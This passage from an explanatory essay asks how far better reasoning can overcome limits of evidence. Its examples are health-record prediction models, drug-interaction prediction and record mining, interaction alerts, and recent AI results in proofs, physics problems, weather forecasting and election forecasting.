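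The successor improved much more at predicting laboratory results after a change of medication. Its average error fell by 18% to 46%, depending on the test. Comet had sorted each result into one of ten equally common ranges, so a slightly high value and a dangerously high one could fall into the same range. The new model used 30 ranges, with finer divisions at the extremes, and also received blood pressure, weight and drug doses. Nagarathnam and colleagues think the finer detail contributed, although they did not test it separately from the larger model and the new training. If they are right, more detail about each patient helped more than tens of millions of additional patients did.

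Researchers do not yet agree on how to scale such models. Comet's results suggest that, with ten times the computing power, the model and its training data should each be about 3.3 times larger. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) suggests about 2.2 times for the model and 4.9 times for the data. Epic's estimate of the best ratio of data to parameters fell from about 1,000 to about 75 between its two versions, after changes to how it encoded records and trained the model. Scaling curves therefore depend heavily on how researchers build the model, so they can't reveal a fixed limit of medicine.

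Waxler and colleagues also tested Comet on something closer to diagnosis. They took patients who eventually received one of nine diagnoses affecting the liver, pancreas or gallbladder, and had the model rank the possibilities using only what was known before the visit when the diagnosis was made. The AUC rose with model size for all nine. For chronic viral hepatitis it went from 0.72 to 0.83, and for pancreatic cancer from 0.77 to 0.82. For acute pancreatitis it reached only 0.59, presumably because the disease begins suddenly and earlier records contain few signs of it. As with Epic's sepsis tool, some of the success may have come from doctors who already suspected the disease.

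Delphi-2M is far smaller, with 2.2 million parameters. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung et al., 2025) reports training it on data from about 400,000 British volunteers and testing it without changes on data from 1.9 million Danes. Models of roughly this size did best with that amount of training data, so a bigger model would have needed data from more people. Among people of the same age and sex, Delphi-2M's average AUC across diseases was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis, falling to 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead.

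When Shmatko and colleagues had the model simulate people's futures from the age of 60, 17% of its diagnoses for the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% when they used only age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were correct. These results suggest that a list of past diagnoses carries only modest information about the next one, but they don't show how much a record can reveal about a current illness.

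Delphi-2M, which predicts disease from a person's entire history of diagnoses, did about as well as established risk scores for heart disease and dementia. For diabetes it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months.

### New variables and who has to measure them

The diabetes result illustrates an important objection to claims about limits, which is that an error floor applies to a particular set of variables, not to the disease itself. Measuring different variables gives a new learning curve with its own floor.

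For example, Carrasco-Zanini, Pietzner and colleagues (2024), in *Proteomic signatures improve risk prediction for common and rare diseases*, used measurements of about 3,000 blood proteins in 41,931 people and followed their health for ten years. They tested whether adding between five and 20 proteins to basic facts such as age, weight, smoking and family history improved the prediction of 218 diseases. They scored the predictions with the C-index, which is similar to the AUC but also takes account of when people fall ill.

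The proteins clearly helped for 67 of the 218 diseases, with a typical gain of 0.07. A few gains were far larger, such as 0.25 for multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) and 0.31 for coeliac disease (a reaction to gluten). At a threshold where one healthy person in ten gets a false alarm, the proteins typically identified 45.5% of future patients for these 67 diseases, compared with 25% for the basic facts. As with the sleep recordings, some of the "future" patients probably already had the disease, although Carrasco-Zanini and colleagues excluded anyone diagnosed in the first six months.

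New variables bring diminishing returns too. Adding proteins gave no clear gain in prediction for most of the 218 diseases. For 64% of the diseases where prediction did improve, five to ten of the thousands of proteins gave all the measurable benefit. *From Proteomic Signatures to Candidate Endotypes* reports that proteins add little to a good clinical score for type 2 diabetes, where HbA1c and body weight are already informative. Genetic scores added even less. They improved prediction for seven of the 23 diseases for which Carrasco-Zanini and colleagues had scores, usually by about 0.03.

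Sceptics can accept all of this and reply that new variables have to be measured, because nobody can work them out from the old ones. A computer can calculate the ratio of two blood values, or how fast one of them is rising, from values already in the record, so neither counts as a new variable. By the data-processing inequality, such calculations cannot lower the error floor.

Pooling records is a partial exception, because it can add facts about each patient as well as more patients. About 42% of the patients in Comet's data had records from more than one organisation. When one hospital holds a woman's old kidney results and another holds her current prescriptions, joining the files gives her doctor evidence that neither hospital had on its own. This requires the hospitals to share data but not to take new measurements.

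The reply is also weaker when the problem is deciding what to measure. Four of the five proteins that predicted multiple myeloma come mainly from plasma cells, the cells that become cancerous in that disease. A good enough reasoner might have proposed some of them from known biology and tested a handful of proteins instead of 3,000. It would still have needed blood samples taken before diagnosis and records of who later became ill.

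## Drug interactions: what can be calculated, counted and discovered

Predicting a drug interaction also takes both known biology and measurement, and a short formula combines the two for one common kind of interaction. Lorberbaum's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Discovering new drug-drug interactions using data science*, cites figures of 74,000 emergency visits and 195,000 hospital admissions a year from interactions in the United States. Interactions fall into two broad groups, and the formula covers only the first. In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how much of another is in the body. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, both drugs act on the same target or process, as when two medicines that each slow clotting together cause a bleed.

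### How one drug raises the level of another

Enzymes in the liver break down many drugs, and one drug can block the enzyme that clears another. Grapefruit juice raises the blood levels of some cholesterol-lowering statins by blocking an enzyme called CYP3A4. Blocking an enzyme can also make a drug weaker. Clopidogrel, which prevents clots, works only after the body converts it into its active form, and many other drugs interfere with that step.

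Suppose an enzyme normally clears a fraction f of a drug, and other routes, such as the kidneys, clear the remaining 1 − f. Let I be the concentration of the blocking drug at the enzyme, and K the concentration that would halve the enzyme's activity. The enzyme then works at 1/(1 + I/K) of its usual rate. If the total clearance was 1 before, it is now f/(1 + I/K) + 1 − f. Exposure is the drug's concentration in the blood added up over time, and it doubles when clearance halves. So exposure rises by a factor of

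1 / (f/(1 + I/K) + 1 − f)

The table gives this factor for three values of f and three strengths of blocking.

| | I/K = 1 | I/K = 10 | I/K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| f = 0.90 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| f = 0.99 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 50.5 |

With a weak blocker, it hardly matters whether f is 0.90 or 0.99. When I/K is 10, the rise is 5.5-fold if f is 0.90 and 10-fold if f is 0.99. The enzyme is then mostly blocked, so clearance depends more on the drug's other routes, which normally handle 10% of it if f is 0.90 and 1% if f is 0.99. Only a measurement can distinguish the two values. If the available studies fit both, a superintelligence would have to give the same range as a pharmacist, unless it found other data that narrowed it.

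Measurements can disagree too. *Mechanistic in vitro studies confirm that inhibition of the renal apical efflux* applies the formula to metformin, a diabetes drug that leaves through the kidneys. Here the inhibitor blocks a pair of transporter proteins instead of an enzyme. The transporters' share of the clearance is measured as 0.66 when researchers inject metformin into a vein and 0.39 when people swallow it. With I/K at 10, the first value predicts a 2.5-fold rise in exposure and the second a 1.5-fold rise.

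The concentration I is also hard to determine. *Prospective Prediction of Dapaconazole Clinical Drug–Drug Interactions* uses the formula to estimate how an antifungal drug would affect several other medicines before any trial of the combinations. Only 3.7% of the dapaconazole in blood plasma is free, and the rest sticks to proteins. Using the total concentration by mistake would overstate I by a factor of 27. If the correct I/K were 1 and f were 0.90, that error would raise the predicted increase from 1.8-fold to 7.6-fold. Careful reasoning prevents the mistake, but the 3.7% had to be measured in a laboratory.

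Even the free concentration in the blood may differ from the concentration inside liver cells, where the enzymes are. No single choice of concentrations is obviously right, so *Improved predictions of time-dependent drug-drug interactions by determination of cytosolic drug concentrations* compares predictions from 12 combinations of liver and gut concentrations with the results of 21 clinical studies. Pharmacologists commonly consider a prediction good if it is within a factor of two of the rise observed in volunteers. By that standard, a prediction of 5.5 would pass if the true figure were anywhere from 2.75 to 11.

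More detailed models can be more accurate, but each refinement needs more measured inputs. *Improving the Working Models for Drug–Drug Interactions* gives a longer version of the formula, with separate terms for the gut and the liver, for blockers that permanently disable an enzyme, and for drugs that make the body produce more of it. Simulations that follow a drug through the whole body are more detailed still, and *High-performance PBPK model for predicting CYP3A4 induction-mediated drug interactions* (2025) found them more accurate than a formula of this kind.

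### The same two drugs in different people

The formula describes an average patient. *Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Drug–Drug Interactions*, a 2023 review, notes that researchers can adapt it to people whose genes give them an unusual version of an enzyme. The table compares three patients whose enzyme works normally, at half strength, or not at all, using a drug with f = 0.90 and a blocker with I/K = 10. A normal patient's exposure without the blocker is set at 1.

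| Enzyme activity | Exposure, drug alone | Exposure with the blocker | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.5-fold |
| Half | 1.8 | 7.1 | 3.9-fold |
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 | None |

The third patient has no interaction, because there is no working enzyme to block, but has the highest exposure of the three and was already at risk before taking the second drug. A doctor who knows only that the two drugs interact would warn the first patient most strongly and might miss the danger to the third. Reasoning about the average patient would not reveal that danger, but a genetic test would, and measuring the drug's level in the blood might.

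### Too many combinations, too few patients

With 2,000 drugs there are about 2 million possible pairs and 1.3 billion possible triples, and nobody could run a trial of each. Hospital records cover millions of people who already take drugs in combination, but most combinations are rare. Suppose that 1% of people take each of three drugs and that the prescriptions are unrelated. Among 100 million patients, about 10,000 would take any given pair of these drugs and about 100 would take all three. In practice, doctors prescribe some drugs together often, which leaves many other pairs with far fewer patients.

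Detecting rare harms takes more patients than that. If a combination seriously harms one patient in 10,000, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 30,000, so about 30,000 patients must take the combination for there to be a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

One case may prove little, because people who take neither drug can have the same heart attack or liver failure. Suppose a problem affects 1 in 1,000 people on one of the drugs and 2 in 1,000 on both. The number of people a study needs in each group is about

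n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The pair in the example has only 10,000 users among 100 million people, so even a national database could easily miss a doubling of the risk.

Known biology makes it possible to predict pharmacokinetic interactions from far fewer measurements. If ten enzymes were responsible for most drug clearance, researchers could measure, for each of 2,000 drugs, how much of it each enzyme clears and how strongly it blocks each enzyme. From those 40,000 measurements, a computer could estimate the exposure for all 2 million pairs and for triples that nobody has ever taken. Inference from existing knowledge should help most with these interactions. The calculation would not reveal two drugs that jointly disturb the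 heart without changing each other's levels.

### Interactions found by searching records

Some researchers have found unsuspected interactions by cross-correlating existing data. The best-known examples come from Nicholas Tatonetti and his colleagues. Tatonetti, Fernald and Altman (2011) searched about 1.8 million reports of side effects sent to the US drug regulator. For most pairs of drugs, few reports mention the harm of interest, so the team looked for a pattern of other side effects that tends to accompany that harm. They checked two of their predictions against hospital records, which supported one and contradicted the other.

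One early finding was that the antidepressant paroxetine and the cholesterol drug pravastatin may raise blood sugar when taken together, although neither does so alone. According to Stanford Medicine's *Dangerous side effect of common drug combination discovered by data mining* (2011), the rise was larger in people with diabetes and also appeared in pre-diabetic mice given both drugs. The mouse result matters because patients' other illnesses and medicines cannot explain it.

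Later data from patients are mixed. *Co-medication of pravastatin and paroxetine* (An, Ravindran and colleagues, 2013) used a separate records database and found that average blood sugar rose from 113 to 132 mg/dL with the combination. A measure of kidney function also fell from 43 to 37, so these patients may have been getting sicker for other reasons. A comparison of Californian primary-care records found no significant difference in blood sugar, but only 65 of its patients took both drugs.

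The largest follow-up study came from GSK, the company that sold paroxetine. It used two American insurance databases and found no higher risk of type 2 diabetes in people who took paroxetine and pravastatin together than in people who took only one of them, though it followed them only briefly on average. The register entry, *Type II Diabetes Mellitus in Patients Exposed to Pravastatin and Paroxetine*, shows that the study excluded anyone who already had diabetes or impaired glucose tolerance, the people in whom the original effect was largest. The study is good evidence that the combination rarely causes diabetes within a year or so, but it hardly tests whether the combination makes existing diabetes harder to control. The interaction is still neither established nor ruled out, fifteen years after the mouse experiments.

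### From 889 signals to one experiment

The second discovery concerns the QT interval, the time on a heart tracing between the start of a heartbeat's electrical signal and the point when the heart has reset for the next one. A long interval can lead to a fatal abnormal heart rhythm. Lorberbaum, who worked in Tatonetti's group, first trained a program on 23 drugs known to lengthen the interval and 530 with no known link to it. The program identified 13 side effects that distinguished the two groups, then searched for pairs of drugs with the same pattern of side effects, excluding any drug already suspected of lengthening the interval.

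The team checked the candidates against 1.6 million heart tracings from 382,221 patients at Columbia's hospital.

| Stage | Drug pairs |
|---|---|
| Matched the side-effect profile | 889 |
| Prescribed together to at least one patient at the hospital | 638 |
| Longer QT interval with both drugs than with either alone | 34 |
| Other medicines did not explain the difference | 8 |
| Went to the laboratory | 1 |

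The 34 are less impressive than they look, because chance would have produced about 24. Patients who need two drugs are also probably sicker than those who need one, which could lengthen the interval whatever the drugs are. The remaining 855 cannot all be counted as false alarms, because the hospital had no patients for 251 of them and too few to tell for many others.

The pair tested in the laboratory was ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, and lansoprazole, a common drug for stomach acid. In the hospital's records, men on both drugs had a QT interval 12 milliseconds longer than men on only one, and for women the difference was 9 milliseconds. A new drug that added 10 milliseconds would have trouble getting approval. However, the size of the effect depends on how the interval is corrected for heart rate. With three other standard corrections, the difference was 5 to 8 milliseconds in men and 1 to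 4 in women.

The researchers then applied the drugs to cells with the potassium channel that most QT-lengthening drugs block. Ceftriaxone alone had no significant effect, and a high dose of lansoprazole alone reduced the current through the channel to 87% of normal. Together, at the highest doses, they reduced it to 42%. That lansoprazole dose was at least two and a half times the level usually found in patients' blood. At a dose somewhat below the usual level, the combination reduced the current only to 89%. In a computer model of a heart cell, that reduction prolonged each beat's electrical signal by 9 milliseconds, which is close to the difference in the patients. A related antibiotic, cefuroxime, showed no such interaction with lansoprazole in the reports, the records or the cells.

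Sean Hennessy, a drug-safety researcher, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the finding was a hypothesis that "deserves to be confirmed or refuted" and was not yet strong enough to change treatment.

Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*, tested the interaction between ceftriaxone and lansoprazole in 31,152 patients at 13 hospitals in Ontario. All of them received ceftriaxone with either lansoprazole or a closely related drug for stomach acid. A dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest occurred in 3.4% of the lansoprazole group and 1.2% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 1.7 percentage points, or one extra case for every 59 people given lansoprazole.

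This is real support, because the team set out to test a specific prediction in new patients. But deaths differed by far more, 7.4 percentage points after the same adjustment. An interaction that works through the heart's rhythm could not plausibly cause four times as many deaths as rhythm problems and cardiac arrests, so some of the gap in deaths must come from differences between the groups that the adjustment missed. Before they received the drugs, 9.3% of the lansoprazole group had been in intensive care, compared with 1.9% of the others, and far more of them had come from nursing homes or had inhaled food or fluid into their lungs. Lansoprazole comes in a form that dissolves in the mouth, which may be why doctors chose it for frail people who had trouble swallowing. Nearly all the recorded events were cardiac arrests, which are common in dying patients whatever the cause.

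Bai and colleagues recommend avoiding the pair, which still makes sense because other acid-reducing drugs do the same job. The two finds show that old records contained interactions worth investigating that no doctor had noticed, but also that the records alone could settle little. A more capable reasoner with the same 1.8 million reports might have ranked the 889 pairs better and seen sooner which of the 34 had another explanation. But it could not have learned from the hospital's records what happens to patients on the 251 pairs that nobody there had taken.

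### Predicting interactions for unfamiliar drugs

When a drug is new, there are no such records, and a prediction has to come from its chemistry and biology. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ColdDDI*, tested how well AI methods do this. They took 1,900 approved drugs and 565,731 interacting pairs from a database called DrugBank, and hid some of the drugs during training. They then asked each method to tell interacting pairs from pairs with no recorded interaction. These are the AUCs for four of the nine methods:

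| Method | Both drugs seen in training | Neither drug seen |
|---|---|---|
| MKG-FENN | 0.999 | 0.563 |
| DeepDDI | 0.997 | 0.672 |
| EmerGNN | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Small language model with extra training | 0.916 | 0.764 |

Several methods look almost perfect at predicting interactions between familiar drugs. They can learn which drugs have many recorded interactions and guess that another pair including one of them will interact too. This doesn't help with a new drug, and the method that scored best on familiar drugs scored close to chance on new ones.

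Most of the remaining success came from pairs where DrugBank lists an enzyme, transporter or target that both drugs share. The language model found 89% to 93% of the interactions in this group, but only 40% to 62% of the others. Liang and colleagues classify about two thirds of the recorded interactions as having no such link listed. Either the link is missing from the database or the drugs affect each other by a longer route. Today's methods can therefore use known chemistry to find a substantial minority of interactions fairly reliably, but they are much weaker on the rest.

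The benchmark also shows that methods with access to the same evidence can differ in how well they use it. EmerGNN and another method, TIGER, drew on the same database of drugs, enzymes and targets. Among pairs of drugs that affected each other's levels through a link listed in the database, EmerGNN found 78% of the interactions and TIGER 46%. When Liang and colleagues hid the names of the shared enzymes and targets, the language model's AUC for this group fell by 8 points, which suggests that it had relied on those names.

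Without special training, only the two commercial language models in the test did fairly well. On a subset of 800 drugs, GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.710 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.751, while 11 downloadable models scored between 0.46 and 0.55, close to chance. After special training, the best of those 11 reached 0.798, but larger trained models were not reliably better. The test did not include the newest models of autumn 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

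The test treats every unrecorded pair of drugs as safe, so a program that correctly predicted an undiscovered interaction would lose marks, and one that was right about every pair could not have scored a perfect 1. The same problem affects some tests of chatbots. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) studied intensive-care patients and used the UpToDate interaction checker as the reference. This can measure how closely a language model reproduces an existing list, but not whether it could improve on one. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) used a broader standard, the official answers to 270 questions about 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists.

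Pharmacists with a language model may do better than either alone. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted 90 medication errors and related problems in 40 written cases. Pharmacists who used the model were 32% more accurate at identifying them than pharmacists without it, and also more accurate than the model alone. They still caught only about two thirds of the problems that could have caused serious harm. In several of the diagnostic trials, doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone. Pharmacists may have done better because they can check a suggested dose or interaction in a minute by looking it up, which doctors can't do with a patient's diagnosis.

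### When the reference books disagree

A doctor who looks up an interaction may get a different answer from each source. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) compares how three widely used databases rate 107 interactions with blood thinners.

| | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "major" | 61% | 16% | 22% |
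| Advice to avoid or replace a drug | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| No action needed | 1% | 12% | 4% |

Agreement between databases can also look better than it is because it includes pairs for which neither lists an interaction. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* (2024) reports that Drugs.com and WebMD gave the same rating to 77% of 19,652 pairs, but in nine tenths of those cases neither had found an interaction. Of the roughly 5,900 pairs for which at least one listed an interaction, they agreed on the severity of only 24%. Databases overlap even less on herbal medicines. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* (2026), a study of patients in Vietnam, found that for each of 104 of the 120 herb and drug pairs, only one of four databases flagged an interaction.

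The editors of these databases can all read the same published research, so some of the disagreement must come from how they judge it, and a better reasoner might judge it more consistently. But the research is often weak, and for many pairs of drugs perhaps nobody knows how dangerous the combination is. Micromedex and Lexicomp each rated the evidence as excellent for fewer than one in ten of the interactions with blood thinners, and as only fair for more than half.

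### Which warnings matter for this patient

In everyday prescribing, the number of warnings is a bigger problem than missing entries. The 1,900 drugs in ColdDDI form about 1.8 million pairs, so DrugBank records an interaction for almost one pair in three. If a patient took ten of these drugs, chosen at random, about 14 of the 45 possible pairs would have recorded interactions, too many for any doctor to treat them all as emergencies.

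Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions as they prescribe, but doctors usually override the warnings. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports override rates of up to 90%, and attributes them to poor design, inconsistent databases and warnings of little clinical relevance. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) counted 7,098 alerts during one year at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 92.2%.

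A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on the danger. In Alanazi and colleagues' count, the most common reason doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%). The next most common was that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Both can be correct responses to a real interaction, but doctors may also choose them because they are the quickest buttons to press, and the count does not show which explanation is right.

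Doctors seem to pay more attention when a warning is based on facts about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied alerts that appeared only if a genetic test had shown that the patient broke down certain painkillers slowly. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361, or 37%. These alerts were about a gene and a drug rather than two drugs, so they are only loosely comparable to ordinary interaction alerts. Still, doctors seemed to be weighing evidence, because they overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and only 4% of the others. A patient who has already taken a drug without trouble is less likely to be harmed by it, although earlier use at a low dose may prove little.

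Better reasoning could help a great deal here, even without discovering any new interactions. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 alerts, or one in 20, concern patients who would come to serious harm if nobody acted. If software used each patient's dose, age, kidney function, genes and other medicines to cut the 1,000 alerts to 100, and kept 45 of the important ones, nearly half of the remaining alerts would matter. Five dangerous combinations would pass without a warning, but that could be far fewer than doctors now miss while clicking through the 950 unimportant alerts.

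How well such software could choose depends on what the chart contains. A doctor about to give an antibiotic to a man on warfarin probably knows that the two can interact. The doctor would find it more useful to know whether the man's dose, kidney function and past clotting results make a bleed likely, and on which day of the course to test his blood again.

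## Other problems with definite answers: proofs, chess, weather and elections

Whether the man on warfarin will bleed has a definite answer. So do the questions of whether White can force checkmate, whether a theorem is true, whether it will rain in Boston ten days from now and who will win an election. But how well machines do compared with people varies widely across such questions. Machines are far ahead at chess and have settled mathematical problems that defeated people for generations, but in mid-2026 they still trailed the best human forecasters of world events. How much of the necessary information the reasoner starts with explains this difference better than whether the question has a definite answer.

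### Chess

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1997, when he was the world's top player, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. He then promoted chess played by teams of a person and a computer, and argued for years that such teams could beat the strongest program playing alone. By around 2013 the human partner no longer added anything. Chess players can see the whole position, so the machines overtook people by making better use of the same information.

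In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' lead over people in chess to speed, and they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. Mathematics is a good test of that explanation because mathematicians can spend decades on a problem.

### A counterexample anyone can check

A polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point by adding and multiplying the old coordinates. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. With one variable, the determinant is the slope. A polynomial with the same nonzero slope everywhere, such as 2x + 3, is a straight line, so another polynomial, (x − 3)/2, reverses it. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether, with more variables, having the same nonzero determinant everywhere also guarantees that another polynomial map reverses the original. The Jacobian conjecture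 is the claim that it does.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, refuted it on 19 July 2026 with a three-dimensional example that he had found using the company's language model Claude Fable 5. These are the new coordinates:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that the map sends to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Anyone can check these values by hand in a few minutes. At the second point, for example, f₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

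Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extends the idea to produce new kinds of counterexample in four and five dimensions. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether a person could have found the example without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows that elementary algebra is enough. He looked for a map whose third coordinate is a product of two simpler polynomials, because no reversible map has such a coordinate. He made the simplest choice at every step until only one number, λ, remained unknown. It had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, which gives λ = −2/3. The result was essentially Alpöge's map in different coordinates.

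So for 87 years mathematicians had the evidence and technique they needed, but had not looked in the right place. However, van den Essen already knew that a counterexample existed, and the clue about the third coordinate came from Alpöge's map, by way of a former student. That made his task easier, just as a doctor can more easily explain symptoms after learning the diagnosis.

The example counts against the view that machines excel only where speed matters, but not decisively. Van den Essen wasn't sure how Claude had found the map, and Claude may have tried a huge number of candidates very quickly.

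### Seventeen million lines

Speed and stamina mattered in work on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number below which primes are counted.

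On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, again found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

Software checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so nobody had to read it to find out whether it was correct. This makes the result more reliable than any medical reference answer. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers ran the checks within a day. They started from a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Several independent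 proof checkers then accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend, which found no errors.

Alpöge had guided Claude for months, so this was not a contest between a machine and people. By contrast, Torres notes that OpenAI published 377 mathematical results in October 2026 and obtained most of them from a single prompt. For the proof, Claude also drew on much of the number theory that people had developed over the last 50 years.

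### Fifty physics calculations

AI's famous proofs are successes that people chose to announce, so they don't show how often AI gets a hard problem right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for theoretical physics, using 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. The answers are easy to check but hard to guess. A leading expert in the right area would typically need a day or less to solve one, and an expert from a neighbouring area considerably longer.

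Five AI agents, each a language model that could write and run programs, tried every problem once with web search and once without it.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

All five agents could search the web and consult the same literature, so the difference between 49 and 21 mostly reflects how well they used it. For example, two of the weaker agents took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime and used them unchanged on a four-dimensional problem. GPT-6 Astra's 49 answers are good evidence that the highest possible score on these problems is close to 100%.

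At first GPT-6 Astra appeared to have made several more mistakes. But when Chandra and colleagues consulted the physicists who had set those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, the AI's answers turned out to be right. A medical panel that makes a mistake often can't find it by redoing a calculation.

No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues point out that the person who sets such a problem starts from the equation, and so has information that the solver lacks. The solution also depended on a loose reading of the question. The only problem that GPT-6 Astra did not solve was therefore the one that came closest to being evidence-limited.

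No physicist took the whole test, so it doesn't show how far the AI is ahead of people. Chandra and colleagues think some models may already surpass the best researchers at concrete calculations of this kind, which apply known methods to new cases. They found current agents much weaker at choosing interesting questions, a task with no definite right answer.

### Weather and the growth of small errors

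A weather forecaster starts with far less of the necessary information than a chess player does. Weather is the standard example of chaos, which AI Impacts defines as exponential growth of uncertainty over time. A 2023 AI Impacts essay reports that large simulations had become steadily better at predicting the next few days, but after about ten days they did worse than a guess based on the location's past climate.

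Suppose that errors in the starting measurements double every two days, and that a forecast becomes useless once they have grown 32-fold. The forecast then lasts ten days. In general, if e is the starting error, E is the error that makes a forecast useless, and d is the doubling time, the forecast lasts for

T = d × log₂(E/e)

Halving the error in the starting measurements adds two days to a weather forecast, so measurements a thousand times as accurate would add only about 20. Because each extra day requires multiplying the accuracy again, AI Impacts concludes that chaos brings diminishing returns to intelligence.

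Greater intelligence might still correct the part of a forecast's error that comes from imperfect theories and approximate calculations. AI Impacts also accepts that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often a region has storms, even when it can't predict a particular storm.

AI has already improved forecasts in the first way. GraphCast, a program that Google DeepMind trained on about four decades of past weather, starts from much the same kind of estimate of the atmosphere as a conventional simulation. In 2023 its developers reported that its forecasts for up to ten days ahead were more accurate than the leading European simulation's on about 90% of the measures they compared, so forecasters had evidently not been using all the information in their measurements.

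Scientists have long put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. In 2025 Vonich and Hakim challenged this by searching for small changes to the starting conditions that would have made the AI model GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 more accurate. The best changes reduced the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. But finding those changes required knowing the later weather. Many of them probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since the same changes reduced another AI model's error by at most 21%. The two-week limit may not be absolute, but nobody has shown how to get beyond it using only the measurements available when the forecast is made.

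Like chance, chaos limits predictions of future illness much more than the diagnosis of a present one.

### Elections and other events

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Testing this requires a way to score probability forecasts. The usual one is the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't.

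The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with people on the same questions. By mid-2026 it had found that the models beat the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, or roughly a year at the recent rate of progress. The institute projected that they would draw level by mid-2027. These results came before the stronger models of autumn 2026, so the gap may have closed sooner. On the figures available, the prediction that AI will not pull clearly ahead has held so far, and it would still hold if AI drew level.

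It is harder to test the reason they give, which is that people are already close to the limit. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the average score is

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

No forecaster can avoid the first term, which is 0.42 for an event with a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.44, so a 10-point mistake adds only 0.02 to the score.

Suppose superforecasters average 0.20 on a set of questions and a model averages 0.24. If 0.18 of each score is unavoidable, superforecasters are nearly perfect and the model makes three times as much avoidable error. If only 0.05 is unavoidable, both have a lot of room to improve and their avoidable errors are similar. We can't tell from the scores which case is true, because nobody knows the true chances of real political events. As in medicine, we would learn more from a clear win for the model than from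 a tie, because a win would show that the human experts had room to improve.

### Persuading people against their own interests

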